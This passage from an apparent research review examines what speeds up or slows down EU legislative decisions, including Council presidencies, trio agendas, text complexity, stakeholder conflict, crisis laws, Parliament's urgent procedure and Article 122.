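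An election deadline therefore speeds up the proposals that meet it, but the rest may take longer. Some of the time saved is also offset by delays to other laws, which officials must put aside to concentrate on those that are nearly finished.

Kirpsza's estimate of the election effect may be too large because the sample includes only proposals that passed by 2009. The sample therefore leaves out slow proposals that were under negotiation shortly before the June 2009 election. This does not affect the 2004 election in the same way, since slow proposals from that time had five more years to pass.

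### Trades within and between proposals

Kirpsza also found that decisions were faster when negotiators traded concessions within a single proposal, and slower when they packaged several proposals together. Within one proposal, for example, Parliament might accept a later start date in return for stricter limits. The same people negotiate both points and can settle them in one meeting.

A package can't pass until its slowest part is ready. If three proposals would be ready after 12, 15 and 24 months, a package of all three takes 24. This fits Schulz and König's assumption that winning a missing vote by making a concession on another law takes time. But delay could also lead to packages, because negotiators may resort to one only after a proposal has been stuck for a long time. In that case, the package might finally get the proposal passed.

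Proposals also took longer when the two main negotiators, Parliament's rapporteur and the Council presidency, were ideologically far apart. A law that takes the recent average of 20 months goes through three or four changes of presidency, so the distance between its negotiators can grow or shrink several times.

### How a presidency can change the pace

The presidency can speed up a proposal by giving it more meeting time, or by asking governments privately what they would accept and then drafting a compromise. It also has a reason to finish the work during its own term. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, found that a state benefits from holding the presidency in the final stages of a law, when it can influence the result.

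The end of each term may therefore work as a deadline. Kirpsza cites Klüver and Sagarzazu's finding that decisions are faster toward the end of a presidency. But terms always end in June and December, just before the summer and Christmas breaks, and negotiators would probably hurry to finish before a break even if the presidency were not changing. Even if the deadline itself has an effect, it may only bring a decision forward by a few weeks.

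Rotation can also cause delay. *The rotating Council presidency hinders legislative continuity in the Council of the European Union* (Warntjen 2013), an article for a general audience, says that frequent changes of presidency sometimes disrupt lawmaking. A government may be close to a compromise when its presidency ends, and the next one may have other priorities.

A presidency can also delay a proposal on purpose. One example from the literature is the directive on end-of-life vehicles, which stalled under a German presidency. Such delay is hard to prove, because a presidency can always say other business was more pressing. In *Many Policies, Little Time*, Vaznonytė (2018) looked for deliberate delay by tracing individual laws step by step, including a regulation on money market funds during Luxembourg's 2015 presidency.

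If a presidency holds up a proposal, any other government or the Commission can ask for a meeting or add an item to the agenda. They rarely gain much by forcing the issue, since a new presidency will take over within six months. A hostile presidency is therefore more likely to delay a proposal by half a year than to stop it for good.

### A proposal that waited ten years

*Overcoming Gridlock* (Warntjen 2013) follows one proposal through many presidencies. In 1994 the Commission proposed a directive to protect workers from noise, vibration, optical radiation and electromagnetic radiation. The Council did not actively consider it for five years. In 1999 the German presidency suggested splitting it into four directives, one for each risk, and within another five years the Council had agreed its position on all four.

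Splitting the proposal helped because a government that objected to one part no longer had to block the rest. Each negotiation was also simpler, and the first agreement made the others look more achievable.

Progress in the working party on noise depended on which country held the Council presidency. Governments with strict rules gain from common EU standards, because their companies then face less competition from countries with weaker rules. Three of these countries, Denmark, Germany and Sweden, put forward all but one of the new compromise texts. The working party met four times under both the German and Finnish presidencies, but only once under the Portuguese presidency.

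The case shows clearly how a presidency can revive a stalled proposal. It is weaker evidence of how often this works, since Warntjen studied a proposal that eventually succeeded. The process still took about ten years, and no presidency got it moving during the first five.

### Control over meeting time

Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, explains how presidencies allocate meeting rooms and interpreters to working parties. Months before a term begins, the future chairs submit their requests, which together exceed what is available. One official from the presidency's Brussels office then decides which requests to grant, partly according to the government's priorities.

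To see how much this matters, Häge measured the time that working parties spent on 17 policy areas from 1995 to 2014. For each area, he calculated its share of all meeting time in each month, removed the long-term trend and divided the remaining variation into three parts:

attention = average + presidency effect + calendar-month effect + random variation

The presidency effect accounted for 37% of the variation in the share of meeting time spent on research, 29% for telecommunications and for development aid, and 28% for fisheries. It should be close to zero if presidencies only followed inherited schedules and reacted to events. For research, the typical deviation was 31% of the average share. If research normally took 5% of meeting time, a typical presidency would raise this to about 6.5% or lower it to about 3.5%.

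The effect was 6% in education and culture and zero in environmental policy. A single working party handles nearly all EU environmental laws and meets every week, so the presidency has little room to add or cancel meetings.

Häge calls this a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass but which cannot prove the explanation right. A crisis that happened to last for one presidency, for example, would look like that presidency's choice. The test also measures shares of meeting time, so more time for research means less for something else. A presidency could therefore speed up the laws it favors without shortening the average time for all laws.

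### Priorities and the number of decisions

Other studies look at what presidencies achieve by controlling the agenda. *Steering the Union* (Warntjen 2007) found that between 1984 and 2001 the Council made more decisions on environmental policy under presidencies held by governments whose parties cared more about the environment. Rüdiger Wurzel's earlier comparison of four British and German presidencies had found little sign of such a link.

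Warntjen's result is puzzling given Häge's finding that presidencies made no difference to the time spent in meetings on the environment. Both results could be right. The periods studied overlap only partly, and a presidency that cannot add meetings can still choose which proposals the working party discusses, offer better compromises or put more proposals before the ministers.

The number of decisions does not measure speed, however. A presidency typically closes 30 to 50 legislative files, according to Kočí and Antal, and many of these will be laws that its predecessors had almost finished. A government that starts difficult negotiations may close few files before its presidency ends.

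Presidencies seem to have kept their influence over the agenda after the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the meetings of national leaders and of foreign ministers their own permanent chairs. Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, coded presidencies' programs from 1997 to 2017 and concluded that presidencies still shape the Council's agenda to a large extent. Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do?*, examined how presidencies' stated goals affect decision-making. Kočí and Antal cite their work to support the point that a government's ability to advance its priorities depends on how effective its administration is.

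### Groups of three presidencies

Since January 2007, member states have held the presidency in fixed groups of three, called trios. Each state still chairs the Council for six months, but the three first agree on a joint 18-month agenda. Van Gruisen tests whether this made the Council faster. He measures the time from the Commission's proposal to the Council's first agreement for 1,927 proposals from 2000 to 2012.

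One test compares monthly averages over the 30 months before and after the change to the trio system. Proposals made under the trio system took about 16% less time (e^(−0.18) = 0.84). With a standard error of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% less time to 2% more. An alternative calculation also estimated a reduction, which was not statistically significant.

The other test, a Cox model of individual proposals, shows a much clearer effect. The adoption rate was 51% higher under the trio system, or 38% higher with additional controls. The full model also includes several features of the presidency. In the table, a ratio above 1 means faster adoption.

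| Feature | Effect van Gruisen expected | Ratio of adoption rates |
|---|---|---|
| Joint agenda of three presidencies | Faster | 1.38 |
| Large member state in the chair | Faster | 1.21 |
| Each earlier presidency the state had held | Faster | 0.98 |
| Greater left–right distance between one presidency and the next | Slower | 1.02 |
| Proposal made in a trio's last three months | Slower | 0.90 (not significant) |

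Experience went with slightly slower decisions, not faster ones. For a state that had held the presidency ten times, the ratio is 0.98^10, or 0.82, which cancels the advantage of being large. (That advantage also faded as proposals aged.)

The result for successive presidencies matters more, because the trio system is supposed to work by smoothing the handover from one government to the next. If handovers between governments with different views caused serious delay, decisions should be slower when the two governments are further apart on the left–right scale. The estimated effect is very small and in the opposite direction. This does not support the explanation, but it is not decisive, since two governments can be close on that scale and still have different priorities.

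The trio system also began at the same time as other changes. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU that month. Van Gruisen expects this slowed decisions, so the true benefit of trios might be larger than the estimate. The 2007 agreement between Parliament and the Council on trilogues is a more serious problem, because it probably made decisions faster. Van Gruisen therefore repeated the analysis using only the consultation procedure, where early agreements with Parliament are impossible, and the result held.

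That check does not rule out every other cause. Like Golub's Thatcher variable, the trio variable captures any lasting change that began around the same time. According to the article, the data also cover laws that were both introduced and adopted in the period. If slow proposals from the last years are missing, decisions in the trio period will look faster than they were. The monthly test is less affected by this error because it stops in 2009, and it showed the weaker effect. A modest gain in speed is therefore plausible, but 51% is probably too high.

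Van Gruisen also tested whether trios reduce the delay caused by disagreement, measured by the left–right distance between the pivotal governments. König's earlier work lacked this measure. Before 2007, each additional unit of squared distance multiplied the adoption rate by 0.97. Under the trio system, this multiplier was 0.97 × 1.03, or almost exactly 1, so disagreement no longer slowed decisions.

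Van Gruisen attributes this to three governments of different size, region and length of membership settling many disputes among themselves before the wider negotiations start. An earlier study by van Gruisen and two colleagues (2017) offers some support. In 1,038 votes on laws between 2007 and 2014, states were more likely to vote in favor while they belonged to the current trio, and holding the presidency itself made no further difference. This suggests that the joint agenda gives all three governments a stake in the laws on it, although the study did not measure how long decisions took.

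Agreement among three governments may not remove the effect of disagreement among 27. Distances on two other scales (support for European integration and contributions to the EU budget) had no effect on speed in van Gruisen's data. The joint agenda also lasts only 18 months, so a law that takes 20 months will pass from one trio to the next at least once.

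## Complex proposals and disagreement among those affected

Most duration studies describe a proposal by its legal form, its subject and the rules for adopting it. Two proposals can match on all three and still differ greatly in difficulty, perhaps because one is ten times as long or because the industries it affects are fighting over it. Some newer studies measure these differences directly, using the Commission's text or what parties, governments and interest groups want.

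### Three ways a text can be complex

In *Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union*, Hurka and Haag (2020) analyzed the text of 889 proposals that the Commission published under the ordinary legislative procedure between 2009 and 2018. They distinguished structural, linguistic and relational complexity.

Structural complexity is the size of a proposal, counted in recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles), paragraphs, subparagraphs, points and indents. Suppose a proposal has three articles, the first with one paragraph, the second with two, and the third with three paragraphs of three points each. It has 1 + 2 + (3 + 9) = 15 elements, plus its recitals. *Policy complexity in the European Union, 1993* (Hurka, Haag and Kaplaner, 2021) reports an average of 62 elements and a maximum of 2,634 in a later collection of 6,154 proposals. A larger proposal gives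 negotiators more to read and more points to bargain over.

Linguistic complexity is the variety of the vocabulary, measured by word entropy:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Here p is a word's share of the text, and the sum covers every different word. In an eight-word text with no repetition, each p is 1/8 and H is 3 bits. If instead one word appears four times, another twice and two others once each, H is 1.75 bits. The average for Commission proposals is 7.0 bits, the same as for a text that uses 128 different words equally often.

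Relational complexity comes from links between provisions. If Article 3 applies only under the conditions in Article 7 and uses a definition from an older directive, a reader has to read both to understand it. In the larger collection, the average proposal has 1.6 references per article to its own provisions and 1.2 to other laws.

### Which kinds lengthen negotiations

Hurka and Haag's summary for general readers, *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU* (2019), compares simple proposals, at the 5th percentile of each complexity measure, with complex ones at the 95th. It tracks proposals until publication in the *Official Journal* and calculates how much larger the share of complex proposals still pending after a given time is than the share of simple ones.

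Larger proposals took much longer to decide. The gap between large and small proposals grew for about two years and then shrank. Cross-references had a much smaller effect, which appeared comparatively late.

Both shares start at 100% and fall toward zero, so the gap between them must eventually close even if size still matters after two years. The following invented example uses log-logistic curves with b = 2 and assumes that complex proposals always take twice as long as simple ones.

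| Age in months | Simple proposals pending | Complex proposals pending | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| 12 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 18 | 31% | 64% | 33 |
| 24 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 48 | 6% | 20% | 14 |

A separate study, Hobmaier's master's thesis *Legislative Duration in the European Union* (2023), used Cox models that allow effects to change as a proposal ages. It found that complexity greatly reduced the adoption rate, but less so for older proposals. As with voting rules, sorting could explain some of this weakening.

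Proposals with a varied vocabulary were at first adopted more slowly, but after about two years those with simple language were harder to finish. Two curves converging on zero can't explain this reversal. Hurka and Haag traced it to proposals that repeatedly empower the Commission to adopt delegated and implementing acts, which are more detailed rules that it makes after a law has passed. Repeating the legal formula makes the vocabulary less varied, but Parliament and the Council often disagree about how much power to hand over.

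The small effect of cross-references may be partly due to measurement error. When Hurka and colleagues checked their software against four human coders on 110 proposals, the software counted recitals and articles almost perfectly but often got the exact number of references wrong. It was much better at ranking proposals by how many references they had. If the earlier study had similar errors, its estimate for references is probably somewhat too low.

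### Distance between the institutions

Complex proposals take more work, but negotiators who want the same thing can still get through them. Hobmaier estimates that, after a certain time, highly complex proposals were more likely to have passed when left–right conflict in the Council was low than simple proposals were when conflict was high.

Klüver and Sagarzazu's *Ideological congruency and decision-making speed* (2013) found that ideological distance between the EU institutions slows lawmaking. This complements König's work on distances among governments and fits Kirpsza's finding on the distance between Parliament's rapporteur and the Council presidency. The spatial model also predicts this slowdown when Parliament lies outside the Council's gridlock interval.

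According to Hurka (2022), in *The institutional and political roots of complex policies*, Klüver and Sagarzazu used the positions of the commissioners' national parties to place the Commission on a scale. These positions usually come from election manifestos, as in König's work, and a general left–right score changes only when governments, parliaments or commissioners change. Hundreds of proposals from the same months would then share nearly the same distance, leaving far fewer distinct observations than laws.

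The kind of disagreement also seems to matter. Hobmaier found that left–right conflict in the Council and in Parliament slowed decisions, while conflict in the Council over European integration was associated with faster ones. The second result is hard to explain, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it because Van Gruisen found no effect for distances between positions on European integration.

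Disagreement may also affect how much a law changes. Drüner and colleagues found that when few alternatives to the status quo had majority support in the Council, decisions took longer and there was less potential for policy change, so longer decisions don't usually lead to bigger reforms.

### Public consultation and interest groups

Consulting companies, associations and citizens before drafting a proposal could shorten the later legislative process by revealing objections early, or lengthen it by encouraging more groups to press their demands. Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that consultation slowed the later process. The consultation itself also takes time.

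However, the Commission has more reason to consult widely on large or controversial proposals. These would take longer anyway, so consultation is probably not the only cause of the extra time.

Chalmers (2014), in *In over their heads*, argues that the effect of consultation also depends on whether decision-makers and their staff can process the submissions, and tests this on more than 750 proposals. On this view, a hundred submissions might help a well-staffed office but overwhelm a small one, so an average effect would be misleading.

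Lei (2023), in *Political factors affecting European Union legislative decision-making speed*, examined what stakeholders said in consultations, not just whether the Commission had consulted them. Proposals took significantly longer when the opinions of interest groups and other stakeholders conflicted more intensely. Decisions also took longer when stakeholders' opinions were negative and governments were divided.

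A likely reason is that opponents of a proposal need allies in the Council. If all governments favor it, an unhappy industry has nobody to argue its case there. If the governments are split, the industry can supply arguments to those that already have doubts, and they can cite its objections when asking for concessions.

To check whether the statistical link was causal, Lei also used process tracing, which reconstructs the steps between a suspected cause and its result in individual cases. The case studies supported the link between divided preferences and long negotiations. They can show that divided preferences prolonged negotiations in the chosen cases, but not how often they delay EU laws in general.

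According to Lei, Brandsma and Meijer (2020) concluded that transparency made no difference to how long negotiations took, which depended solely on the political complexity of the issue. Openness might have been expected to slow negotiations, because negotiators find it harder to abandon a position they have defended in public. "Solely" is too strong, because there is evidence that procedures also matter, particularly the slowdown in agriculture after Parliament gained its veto. But the finding is a reason to be wary of raw comparisons between open and closed negotiations, since controversy both attracts attention and makes negotiations longer.

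### How complexity can distort the effect of voting rules

Studies of voting rules face the same problem, because the subjects that need unanimity may be hard ones under any rule. In this invented example, the voting rule has no effect at all:

| Voting rule | Share of hard proposals | Months for an easy proposal | Months for a hard proposal | Average months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 20% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
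| Unanimity | 80% | 10 | 30 | 26 |

Comparing easy proposals with easy ones and hard with hard correctly shows that unanimity adds no time, although the overall averages make it appear to add 12 months, or 86%.

Controls for policy area and legal instrument, like those of Schulz and König, only partly solve this problem, because two proposed environmental directives can differ greatly in size and detail. Hobmaier added measures of the text and still found that majority voting sped up decisions considerably, so textual complexity is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of majority voting. Political sensitivity might still explain some of it, because a short tax proposal can be more sensitive than a long proposal on food labels.

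Textual complexity could hide some of the delay caused by unanimity. Hurka compared 1,771 new proposals from 1994 to 2021 and found that the Commission writes more complex drafts when Parliament has a veto. Moving from consultation to co-decision raised word entropy by 0.29 bits, or 0.4 standard deviations, and made texts longer and harder to read. Co-decision nearly always comes with majority voting, so proposals under majority voting may be more complex. A model without text measures would then make majority voting look slower than it is.

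For Parliament's power, the bias is in the opposite direction. In models without text measures, the estimated effect of Parliament's power includes all the delay that comes with longer and denser drafts. This is a mistake if the subjects under co-decision simply need more detailed rules. But if the Commission adds detail because it must satisfy another institution, the delay is a real, indirect result of Parliament's power, and a model that holds length constant removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure.

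Hurka's comparison accounts for policy area, legal instrument and long-term trends, which favors the second explanation. Hobmaier, by contrast, rejected the idea that the Commission adjusts complexity to the conditions it expects. Hurka's result seems stronger because it appears in vocabulary, readability and length.

Häge's before-and-after study of the Lisbon Treaty avoids comparing different subjects, but it would still count any lengthening of farm proposals after 2009 as part of the effect of Parliament's veto. Hurka and colleagues found that complexity rose substantially in some areas, including agriculture.

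They also found that the average size of proposals under consultation and co-decision grew roughly sixfold between 1993 and 2021, mostly before Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission took office in 2014. Researchers who study these decades without measuring size can easily mistake its effect for that of enlargement or treaty reform. Decision times did not grow nearly as much, so the institutions must have become better at handling long texts, or much of the added text was uncontroversial.

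### Limits of measuring the text

Word counts and cross-references measure how hard a law is to read, not how hard it is to agree on. Hurka uses the example of private firearms to explain where complex laws come from. A complete ban fits into one sentence, and so does complete legalization. A compromise has to specify who may own which weapons and under what conditions, so it is longer and more varied than either. The complicated text may be the quickest to pass because it is the only one both sides can accept.

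Negotiators themselves lengthen texts. Hurka and Haag measured the Commission's original proposal, which prevents amendments made during a long negotiation from being mistaken for its cause. But this measure misses complexity that negotiators add later, and the Commission may already have written compromises into its draft. Hurka found the most complex language when the commissioners were divided and their median member was far from the political center. A complicated draft can therefore reflect disagreement that would have delayed even a simpler one.

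Earlier studies often measured a proposal's complexity only by its number of recitals, although recitals have no independent legal effect. According to research that Hurka and colleagues cite, drafters increasingly use recitals to make political statements and reach compromises. Adding a recital may satisfy a government that failed to change an article, so more recitals do not always mean more obstacles.

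In Senninger's *What makes policy complex*, people recruited online compared pairs of policy texts. Sophisticated language and ties to other rules both affected how well they understood the texts. This supports using the text measures for reading difficulty, but measuring political difficulty requires separate data on what governments and interest groups want.

A shorter proposal may not save time overall if it leaves the details to delegated acts, since the Commission still has to write those rules after the law passes. Member states also implemented more complex directives less well, according to *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union* (Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner, 2025), a study of about 1,000 directives from 1994 to 2022. Zeppelin University's *Legal complexity undermines effective climate policy implementation* (2026) notes that complexity in climate law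 may reflect either political compromise or technical requirements. Cutting text that serves no purpose could speed up both negotiation and implementation, but the dispute could reopen if the cuts remove conditions that made a compromise possible.

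## Crises, urgent procedures and pressure from national leaders

In a crisis, the EU can pass a law within weeks, even when Parliament and the Council both have to approve it. But the asylum reform that the Commission first proposed in 2016, after the 2015 refugee crisis, became law only in 2024. A crisis creates urgency but may not create agreement, and the effects of the two are hard to separate in data on how long laws take.

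### Crisis laws from 1999 to 2024

Bressanelli and colleagues tracked 2,139 co-decided laws and pending proposals month by month between July 1999 and August 2024. They counted a proposal as crisis-related if the Commission's explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for a proposal, presented it as a response to one of seven crises: the financial and eurozone crisis, asylum and migration, Covid-19, climate change, Brexit, energy supply, or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A passing mention, such as a remark that the financial crisis had reduced investment, was not enough.

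Crisis-related proposals passed faster than others. In a Cox model that controlled for factors including complexity, type of law and media attention, their adoption rate was 78% higher. At that ratio, when half of the other proposals have passed, about 71% of similar crisis-related ones have too. The difference was largest at the start. After the Lisbon Treaty, crisis-related proposals had 5.2 times the adoption rate of others in the first eight months, compared with 1.9 times over the whole procedure.

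The pandemic and the war in Ukraine do not account for the whole result. The estimated adoption rate is still 70% higher when the data end in March 2017, and 50% higher when they cover only the years before the Lisbon Treaty. Even so, important crisis laws can take more than a year. The "Six-Pack" and "Two-Pack", two sets of laws on economic governance from the eurozone crisis, took 405 and 545 days, compared with the overall average of 639.

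The definition of a crisis is broad enough to include climate change, which will last for decades. Few climate laws are as urgent as a law on vaccines in a pandemic, so the estimate is probably too low for sudden emergencies. The Commission also writes the memoranda, and if it tends to present proposals as crisis responses when they already have wide support, the estimate is too high.

The estimate also compares crisis laws with other proposals. If crisis laws push other work back, part of the 78% reflects delays to other laws rather than time saved on crisis laws.

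### What national leaders add

The heads of state or government meet in the European Council, which is separate from the Council of ministers and has no legislative role. After each summit, it publishes conclusions in which it often names particular proposals and urges ministers and Parliament to act on them. Bressanelli and colleagues treated a proposal as a priority for twelve months after such a mention. Leaders prioritized 305 of the 2,139 proposals (14%) at least once.

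The researchers also interviewed 20 current and former officials, advisers and politicians in 2023. One said that a minister who fails to reach a deal after the leaders have agreed on an issue damages their own reputation. Leaders cannot instruct members of Parliament in the same way, but they usually head the national parties that choose candidates for European elections.

With the same controls, the leaders' support raised the adoption rate by 23%, much less than a crisis did. The effect was strongest in roughly the first six months of a proposal's life. It weakened from about 18 months and disappeared at about 30 months, an age that 379 proposals (18%) reached. The results therefore do not support the leaders' reputation for breaking deadlocks.

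However, leaders may mention an old proposal because it is stuck. They named a 1998 proposal on coordinating social security systems in five sets of conclusions, and it counted as a priority for 35 of its 57 months. The mentions coincided with a long delay but did not necessarily cause it.

Leaders also seem to choose difficult proposals. According to the think tank CEPS (2025), they especially favor laws that redistribute money, expand the EU's powers or respond to a crisis. Without controls, their priorities had a 27% lower adoption rate than other proposals before the Lisbon Treaty and about the same rate afterwards. The positive effect appears only after the model adjusts for difficulty. If the model misses some of it, the leaders' real influence is greater than the estimated 23%.

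The pattern is similar for the Commission's own priorities. Proposals in its annual work programme had a 36% lower adoption rate than other proposals, even after controlling for other factors, perhaps because the Commission highlights laws it expects to be controversial.

Bressanelli and colleagues conclude that the leaders' influence was greatest after the Lisbon Treaty, which made the European Council a formal institution. Over the whole procedure, the leaders' support raised the adoption rate by 49% after the treaty and had no significant effect before it. But in the first eight months of a proposal, their support multiplied the adoption rate by an estimated 4.4 before the treaty and 1.7 after it. Both estimates are imprecise. They suggest that the leaders' influence lasted longer after 2009, not that their initial effect became stronger.

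The leaders' support made no measurable difference for crisis-related laws. Bressanelli and colleagues suggest this is because everyone involved already treats these laws as urgent. The estimated effect is a 4% higher adoption rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% lower to 55% higher, so a moderate effect is still possible. The model also has no controls.

Leaders have a larger role in case studies. *The elephant in the room* (Zgaga, 2026) examines how the European Council dominated decisions on the EU's pandemic recovery fund and on sanctions against Russia. This is compatible with the statistical study's finding, because leaders can determine what a law contains without making it pass sooner. The statistical study also excludes sanctions because they do not go through co-decision.

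### How Parliament's urgent procedure works

The Commission or the Council can ask Parliament to treat a proposal as urgent. If the plenary agrees, it can vote on the proposal after little or no committee work.

The EU's law on ammunition production took 78 days from proposal to signature. The Commission proposed it on 3 May 2023 to speed up deliveries to Ukraine and refill national stocks. Parliament agreed to use the urgent procedure six days later and adopted its negotiating position on 1 June. Negotiators held trilogues on 6 and 11 July, Parliament approved the deal on 13 July, and Parliament and the Council signed the law on 20 July.

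According to the European Parliament, laws passed under the urgent procedure took 1.7 months on average in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament used the procedure for 61 of the 415 laws it concluded, including 29 in 2020 and 17 in 2022. Most concerned the pandemic (26), the war in Ukraine (17) or Brexit (15). The Commission tabled 35 proposals in response to Covid-19 and 32 in response to Russia's invasion. Many of these crisis proposals therefore did not go through the urgent procedure.

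### How much time the urgent procedure saves

The other laws of that term took 24 months on average, about 22 months longer than the urgent ones. That gap greatly overstates the time saved by the urgent procedure, because Parliament does not choose urgent proposals at random. Parliament describes these proposals as targeted responses of limited scope, many of them temporary. One only relaxed the rules for spending EU regional funds during the pandemic. Only six of the 61 urgent proposals needed trilogues. Members of Parliament who want to rewrite a proposal also have little reason to vote for urgency.

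Uncontroversial laws can pass quickly without the urgent procedure. In February 2023 the Commission proposed special rules for medicines sold in Northern Ireland. Parliament and the Council negotiated amendments under the normal procedure, Parliament approved the result by 617 votes to 3, and the law was ready for signature after three and a half months. If a typical urgent proposal would otherwise have taken that long, the urgent procedure saves less than two months. The saving could be larger, because negotiators also hurried to finish the Northern Ireland law.

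Parliament can also save time with the simplified procedure, in which a committee adopts its position without the usual detailed discussion unless a tenth of its members object. Parliament used it for 20 laws in the same term. One of them, which gave the European Investment Fund more capital in response to the pandemic, took 37 days from proposal to signature. Parliament made no amendments, and only 30 members voted against it.

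Some urgent laws were substantial, however. The six that needed trilogues included the ammunition law and rules on gas storage and on the Covid-19 certificates that people used to travel within the EU. These laws show that Parliament and the Council can negotiate a substantial text quickly when they agree on its purpose.

Crisis-related proposals were adopted faster than others, even though they were apparently harder than average, judging by their length, media attention, new EU powers and other features. Their adoption rate was 29% higher without controls and 78% higher when the model controlled for these features. But the model does not measure whether governments already agreed on a proposal or whether Parliament used the urgent procedure, so it cannot show how much of the speed came from the crisis, the procedure or prior agreement.

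### Acting without Parliament's approval

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Council to adopt emergency economic measures on a Commission proposal, by qualified majority and without a vote in Parliament. The first part covers measures suited to the economic situation, especially during severe shortages of certain products. The second covers financial help for a member state in serious difficulty because of a natural disaster or another exceptional event beyond its control.

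Measures under Article 122 must be targeted, temporary and proportionate to the situation. The EU cannot use them to regulate a subject permanently or to get around the normal procedures, although the Council has wide discretion to judge whether a situation qualifies. The Commission made 14 proposals under the article from 2020 to 2023, compared with five in the previous decade. Bressanelli and colleagues exclude Article 122 measures because they do not go through co-decision, so their study does not cover all of the EU's crisis lawmaking.

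The EU used Article 122 to create Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers member states long-term loans for defense. The news site Eunews reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen chose the article in March 2025 to speed up the proposal and avoid a vote in Parliament. The Council gave its final approval on 27 May, just over two months later.

Parliament took the Council to court over this choice. According to its *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry*, Parliament asked the judges to keep the regulation in effect in the meantime. It therefore objected to the procedure without trying to stop the loans. In *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court of Justice to uphold the regulation but also sees the case as a sign that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

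A decision can take more than a year even when Parliament is left out. In September 2021 the Commission proposed rules under Article 122 for securing medical supplies in a health emergency, and the Council adopted them 13 months later, in October 2022. Ministers had less reason to hurry because the rules were for future emergencies. They may also have waited for a related law on health threats, which needed Parliament's approval and followed a month later.

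### Why the pandemic produced agreement and the refugee crisis did not

The asylum reform shows how slow the EU can be after a crisis. The Commission made its first proposals in 2016, but the Council blocked the most important ones, on asylum procedures and on which country must examine an application. The Commission tried again in 2020 with new and amended proposals. Parliament and five successive Council presidencies then agreed on a timetable to finish before the 2024 European election. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after several days of trilogues, and the Council adopted the laws in May 2024.

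Governments found it easier to agree during the pandemic than during the refugee crisis because the pandemic threatened lives and the economy in every member state at nearly the same time. It was also new, so governments had fewer fixed positions to defend. The refugee crisis affected countries very unevenly. Greece and Italy received most of the arrivals, and many refugees went on to Germany and Sweden, while Poland and the Baltic states were hardly affected. Governments had already been arguing about asylum for years, and the pressure on them fell after the EU's agreement with Turkey in March 2016.

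In the spatial model, whether a crisis breaks gridlock depends on which governments it moves. In the earlier example, seven governments stand at points 1 to 7, five votes are enough and the status quo is at 3.5, so nothing can pass. If a crisis moves every government three points to the right, they stand at 4 to 10 and all want to move policy to the right, so a proposal could pass even under unanimity. But if the crisis moves only the governments at 5, 6 and 7, to 8, 9 and 10, the gridlock interval widens from 3 to 5 to 3 to 8, and the status quo still cannot change.

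This explanation is convincing, but it is based on only two crises, and the laws at issue also differed. Many urgent pandemic laws were temporary, whereas the asylum reform had to settle permanently which governments would be responsible for asylum seekers. A permanent reform like this would probably have been slow even if the crisis had affected all member states equally.

Cooperation during the pandemic was not immediate either. *The emergency lane*, an opinion piece from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, points out that governments first closed borders and banned exports of medical goods. It adds that by mid-2024, about 50 months after the first lockdowns, the EU had paid out less than half of the grants and less than a quarter of the loans in its recovery fund. Studies of how long decisions take do not count this delay.

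### The cost to scrutiny

Faster procedures leave less time to check a proposal. Members of Parliament complained that the other institutions had not warned them about upcoming urgent proposals, and that committees had too little say. Parliament tightened its rules in 2024. The Commission and the Council must now justify each request for urgency in detail, and the plenary should have a committee report before it votes, though it can make exceptions. For proposals under Article 122, Parliament now also calls on the Commission's president to explain the choice of that article to the plenary.

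The Commission can also save time before it makes a proposal by skipping the impact assessment and the public consultation, which normally lasts at least twelve weeks. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined three cases in which the Commission had done this on grounds of urgency in her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), and found shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration. The Commission's rules did not define urgency, and in two of the cases it could not produce a written record of the decision to skip the usual steps.

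One case concerned changes to the rules that require large companies to check their supply chains for harm to people and the environment. The Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening. The minimum is normally ten working days, or 48 hours for urgent proposals. The Commission replied that every department it consulted had commented in time, but Anjinho was not convinced that they could all give meaningful advice so quickly.

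The three cases also show that calling a proposal urgent does not make it pass quickly.

| Subject | Proposed | Progress by 25 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm policy | 15 March 2024 | Adopted after 59 days |
| Companies' supply chains | 26 February 2025 | Parliament adopted its negotiating position after 260 days |
| Migrant smuggling (two proposals) | 28 November 2023 | Still pending after almost two years |

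The Commission argued that the quick adoption of the farm law, without substantial changes, confirmed that the law was urgent. The speed is better evidence that Parliament and the governments agreed on how to respond to the 2024 farmers' protests than that the law was urgent, and it does not show that they had enough information. Before proposing the law, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organizations, although the law relaxed environmental rules. It published its supporting evidence seven months after the law passed.

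These cases may be part of a wider change. According to GreenDeal-NET's *Speed vs. Legitimacy in EU Policymaking*, the Commission has since 2024 disregarded its requirements on impact assessment and consultation for ten "omnibus" proposals, which amend several laws at once. The paper argues that good preparation and speed are compatible, although Rasmussen and Toshkov's finding on consultation gives some reason to doubt this.

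In April 2026 the Commission listed four factors for judging urgency: actual or expected crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), Anjinho closed the three cases but called the last factor too vague. She warned that the Commission could use it to justify rushing through its political priorities, and that urgent lawmaking could become the norm. Even if the Commission publishes its evidence within three months, as promised, a law that moves as quickly as the farm law did could pass a month before the evidence appears.

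## Decision times in other international organizations

Every EU law begins with a dated proposal, which makes the length of EU lawmaking unusually easy to measure. Most other international organizations have no equivalent, so researchers choose their own starting point, such as the outbreak of fighting, a government's request for help or a sharp fall in a currency. The studies below cover regional organizations' peace operations, the Security Council of the United Nations (UN), and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

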